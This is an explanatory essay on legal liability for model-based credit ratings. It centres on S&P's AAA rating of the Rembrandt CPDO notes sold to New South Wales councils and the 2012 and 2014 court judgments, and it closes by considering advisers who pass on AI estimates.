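In the United States, the lender's notice would list the unpaid bill as a reason and name the bureau. The applicant could dispute the entry, and the bureau would normally have 30 days to investigate. The lender would not have to reopen her application. In the United Kingdom, a senior manager would be unlikely to face a penalty for this one refusal, but could face one after ignoring hundreds of complaints about people with the same name.

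The case changes if the telephone bill is really hers and the 86% is well calibrated. She may be one of the 86 in 100 who would repay, but the bank has correctly judged that lending to everyone with her score would lose money. It still owes her an explanation and a review, but none of these rules makes the refusal unlawful merely because she would have repaid.

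## Who is liable when investors rely on a model-based rating

Thirteen local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought about A$16 million of a credit product called the Rembrandt notes in 2006 and 2007. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given the notes its highest grade, AAA. Within two years the councils had lost more than 90% of their money. They could not examine the model behind the grade, so the courts had to decide what a AAA grade means to such a buyer and who pays if the agency was careless.

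### How the notes were meant to pay

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented this type of product, a constant proportion debt obligation, in 2006. Buyers were in effect selling insurance against default by the companies in two market indices, collecting premiums and paying out if a company defaulted. Every six months, the old insurance contract was replaced with a new one at the current premium. Each dollar invested backed up to 15 dollars of insurance.

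Suppose a council invests A$1 million, and the notes insure A$15 million of debt at 0.36% a year, which earns A$54,000. Six months later, investors are more worried about defaults, and the premium has risen to 0.76%. The old contract earns A$60,000 a year less than a new one would and has almost five years left, so closing it costs nearly A$300,000. The next contract earns A$114,000 a year. If the premium then falls back to 0.36%, closing that contract recovers the loss. If the premium instead rises by another percentage point, closing the contract costs about another A$710,000, and less than a tenth of the investment is left. This example leaves out defaults, fees and interest.

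The notes therefore did well if premiums rose and then fell back, but not if premiums kept rising. They also kept their exposure high after losses, which ABN Amro itself compared to doubling one's bets in a casino. If their value fell below 10% of the original investment, they closed permanently and paid out what remained.

Premiums rose in the financial crisis and did not fall back. S&P cut its rating to BBB+ in February 2008, when the notes had already lost more than 60% of their value. The notes closed that October. The trial judge did not accept that the crisis was the "real, essential or effective cause" of the loss, according to the extract in North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012). A long rise in premiums was a risk built into the product.

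### How S&P arrived at AAA

According to the court's summary of Justice Jagot's 2012 judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, S&P used a computer model to simulate the notes' ten-year life, generally 100,000 times. The notes could earn a AAA rating only if they failed to meet their obligations in fewer than 0.728% of the runs. The simulated premiums varied randomly within limits set by inputs that someone had to choose.

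ABN Amro knew S&P's methods well and had hired two former S&P employees. It worked out a set of inputs that would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to adopt them. S&P had no finished model of its own for these products, so it adapted one that ABN Amro had built for an earlier product.

| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's choice | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium at the start | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% at first, but 0.29% when S&P rated the councils' notes |
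| Long-term average premium | 1.00% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% | Slightly more than half of ABN Amro's figure |
| Volatility of premiums | 25% | 15% | 28% or 29% |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% | 40% | A reasonable figure for normal conditions |
| Assumed gain from replacing contracts | 7% | 7% | Defensible, but with no allowance for bad conditions |

The volatility figure was the most serious error. S&P had used 35% for a similar product and at first wanted to use it here too, which would have ruled out a AAA rating given the bank's other inputs. ABN Amro then stated in five written messages that the indices' actual volatility had averaged 15%. S&P believed this and did not calculate the figure itself, although it could easily have done so.

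S&P did question the long-term premium. In the model, a higher average premium made the notes safer, perhaps partly because the model did not link higher premiums to more defaults. S&P's rating committee thought 1% was too high and added a period of lower premiums, but combined this period with the low volatility that S&P wrongly believed was normal. S&P's attempt at caution therefore produced a more favourable volatility figure than the bank had proposed. The low premiums also lasted only one year in the model. With two years, the notes would not have qualified for AAA, and Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year.

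The model also left out the cost of replacing contracts after companies in the indices had been downgraded. Potential investors asked ABN Amro about this, but the bank did not raise the matter with S&P because it feared opening "a can of worms".

By October 2006, when S&P graded the councils' notes, it had decided that volatility should be 25%. Premiums had also fallen since the first version of the product. Correcting either input would have lowered the notes' grade below AAA. S&P treated the notes as a copy of an earlier version and did not model them. A senior analyst who had worked on the product wrote of S&P's ratings that "they had nothing to do with the model".

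### The 2012 judgment

The councils bought the notes from Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company that councils' associations had founded to give councils more power when they deposited spare funds. After the associations sold it in 2004, LGFS lost business to sellers of complex credit products and asked ABN Amro for notes with a high rating and a good return. LGFS did not tell the councils about its conflict of interest or how far the notes' value could swing.

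Jagot held all three companies liable to the councils.

| Company | Main findings | Share of the councils' loss |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | It rated the notes negligently and misled investors | One third |
| ABN Amro | It misled investors and was knowingly involved in S&P's misleading conduct | One third |
| LGFS | It misled the councils, hid its conflict of interest and had no licence to sell such a product | One third |

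Only two of the councils had a contract with LGFS for financial advice. The others had dealt with it for years and believed it would act in their interests, which was enough to make it their fiduciary, meaning it had to put their interests before its own.

LGFS itself lost nearly A$16 million on the roughly A$26 million of notes it had kept, and S&P and ABN Amro each had to pay half of that loss. ABN Amro had also broken its contract with LGFS, which required it to structure notes that merited the rating.

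### The 2014 appeal

Three appeal judges upheld nearly all of this in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*. By then, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but denied owing investors any duty of care. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) describes its main arguments, including that almost anyone might read its ratings, so a duty to readers would have no limit. The judges replied that S&P owed this duty only to people who bought these notes. S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, which allowed for no more than 80 buyers. It had no contract with them, but ABN Amro had paid for the rating so that buyers could use it.

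The appeal court changed how the loss was divided. Suppose a council lost A$900,000. With equal shares, it could claim A$300,000 from each of the three companies, and if one went bankrupt, the council would bear that third. The judges ruled that each company was liable for the whole amount under a law against false statements about financial products, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment finding financial institution reseller and ratings*. The council could therefore collect all A$900,000 from any company able to pay. Liability for negligence was still split equally, as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) notes. In 2015 Australia's highest court interpreted the rule on dividing losses the same way in another case, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*.

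### What a AAA grade tells a buyer

S&P's model produced a failure rate that depended on its inputs, which is close to a credit risk score. The courts treated the AAA grade as something more, an expert's assessment of one particular product. By issuing it, S&P told investors that the notes' capacity to meet their obligations was "extremely strong". It also implied that it had reasonable grounds for this opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it. The courts found that neither claim was true and that S&P knew this.

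The courts examined how S&P had reached its opinion rather than treating the notes' collapse as proof in itself that the grade was wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues recommend this approach. De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, points out that the court did not have to decide which grade would have been correct. It only had to find that no reasonable agency would have made S&P's errors.

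S&P also relied on its disclaimers, which stated that a rating was not investment advice. The judges agreed, according to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*, but held that the disclaimers did not cover the rating's implied claim that S&P had taken reasonable care and had reasonable grounds for its opinion. An agency can warn investors that it does not know whether a product suits them, but if it takes payment for an opinion they are meant to use, it cannot disclaim responsibility for how it formed that opinion.

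Even a sound AAA grade would have covered only whether the notes would meet their obligations over ten years, not what a council would get if it had to sell them early. Notes that eventually paid in full could still have lost half their value along the way. Councils needed to know about this risk, but LGFS did not explain it, and anyone who took the grade as a complete assessment would have missed it.

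### Whether the councils should have checked

S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS all argued that the councils were partly to blame for their losses, and both courts rejected this. Jones Day reports that the grade was the only information available about the notes' creditworthiness, and that the councils could not reproduce or "second-guess" it. The appeal judges wrote that the councils' witnesses "did not know what they did not know", as quoted in Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*. The councils relied heavily on a model's output, but this was not quite automation bias, because they had no evidence against the grade that they could understand. S&P did have such evidence by the time it graded their notes.

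Clarke and Edwards object that the judges never properly asked whether it was reasonable to rely on the grade alone. An investor who cannot assess the risk of default could pay an independent adviser or buy something simpler. If the law compensates investors who do neither, they have less reason to be careful. The objection applies more strongly to LGFS, a financial company that recovered its own losses in full, than to the councils, which had an adviser they trusted.

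Financial regulators also wanted investors to rely less on ratings. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles against mechanistic reliance on ratings, under which investors should make their own credit assessments. European legislation of 2013 lets investors sue a rating agency, but on narrower grounds than in Australia. De Bruyne explains that an investor must show that the agency intentionally or through gross negligence broke one of a list of rules, and that this affected the rating. The investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably or with due care.

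An independent assessment is expensive for a small investor. If modelling the notes cost A$100,000, that would be 10% of a A$1 million holding, which could easily exceed several years' extra interest. It would be only about 0.6% of the A$16 million that the 13 councils invested together, so they could have afforded it as a group. LGFS had begun as a way for councils to pool their resources, but by 2006 it had new owners and needed to sell the notes.

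A small investor can still follow a rule that needs no model, such as refusing any product unless someone with no stake in the sale can explain how it might lose most of its value. For the Rembrandt notes, an honest explanation would have mentioned the fifteenfold exposure and a long rise in premiums. It probably would not have revealed the false volatility figure, which only S&P and ABN Amro could have found. It is therefore reasonable to expect investors to follow such a rule and still hold the agency responsible for its calculations.

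On the courts' reasoning, an agency would not be liable for giving AAA to notes that later failed if it had checked its inputs and tested bad conditions. S&P nevertheless argued that the 2012 judgment would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". Compensation comes too late to replace an investor's own caution. The councils sued in 2009 and did not win the appeal until 2014.

### Advisers and fund managers who use AI

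Neither judgment concerned AI, but an adviser who passes on an AI system's estimate is in a similar position to LGFS. LGFS reported S&P's grade accurately and presumably believed it, since it kept more than half of the notes. It was liable for what it said and left out about the notes and its own interests. Suppose an adviser recommends a bond to a small charity because an AI system puts the bond's chance of default at 0.5%. By the same reasoning, accurately naming the source of that estimate would not protect the adviser if they hid a commission or called the bond suitable without knowing the charity's needs.

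An adviser or fund manager who builds the AI system and presents its estimates as expert opinion is in a position closer to S&P's. Clients could argue that presenting an estimate this way implies that the adviser or manager had reasonable grounds for it and took reasonable care, including by checking the data. The EU's AI Act would add little, because its high-risk category for credit scoring covers assessments of people, not of bonds or notes.

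The argument is weaker against a company that only supplies a general-purpose language model. S&P's duty depended on a known product, a limited group of buyers and a rating made for their use. A developer whose model answers anyone's questions about any investment knows none of these in advance. A company that sells AI ratings of particular bonds to their buyers would be easier to sue.

Professional investors may have less protection than their clients. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that a duty of care is much harder to establish if investors can assess the risk themselves or pay someone to do so, or if the product is fairly simple. A fund manager who buys a faulty AI rating might therefore be unable to recover the loss from the supplier, yet still be liable to clients who, like the councils, could not examine the model.

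Proving carelessness could also be harder. S&P's worst error was a single number that anyone with the indices' price history could check, and its staff had discussed the problems in writing. A neural network's error may not come from any one input, and an adviser who asks a language model for an opinion may keep no record of the question or the model's version. It would then be hard for a client to show that the adviser lacked reasonable grounds, or for a careful adviser to show that they had them.
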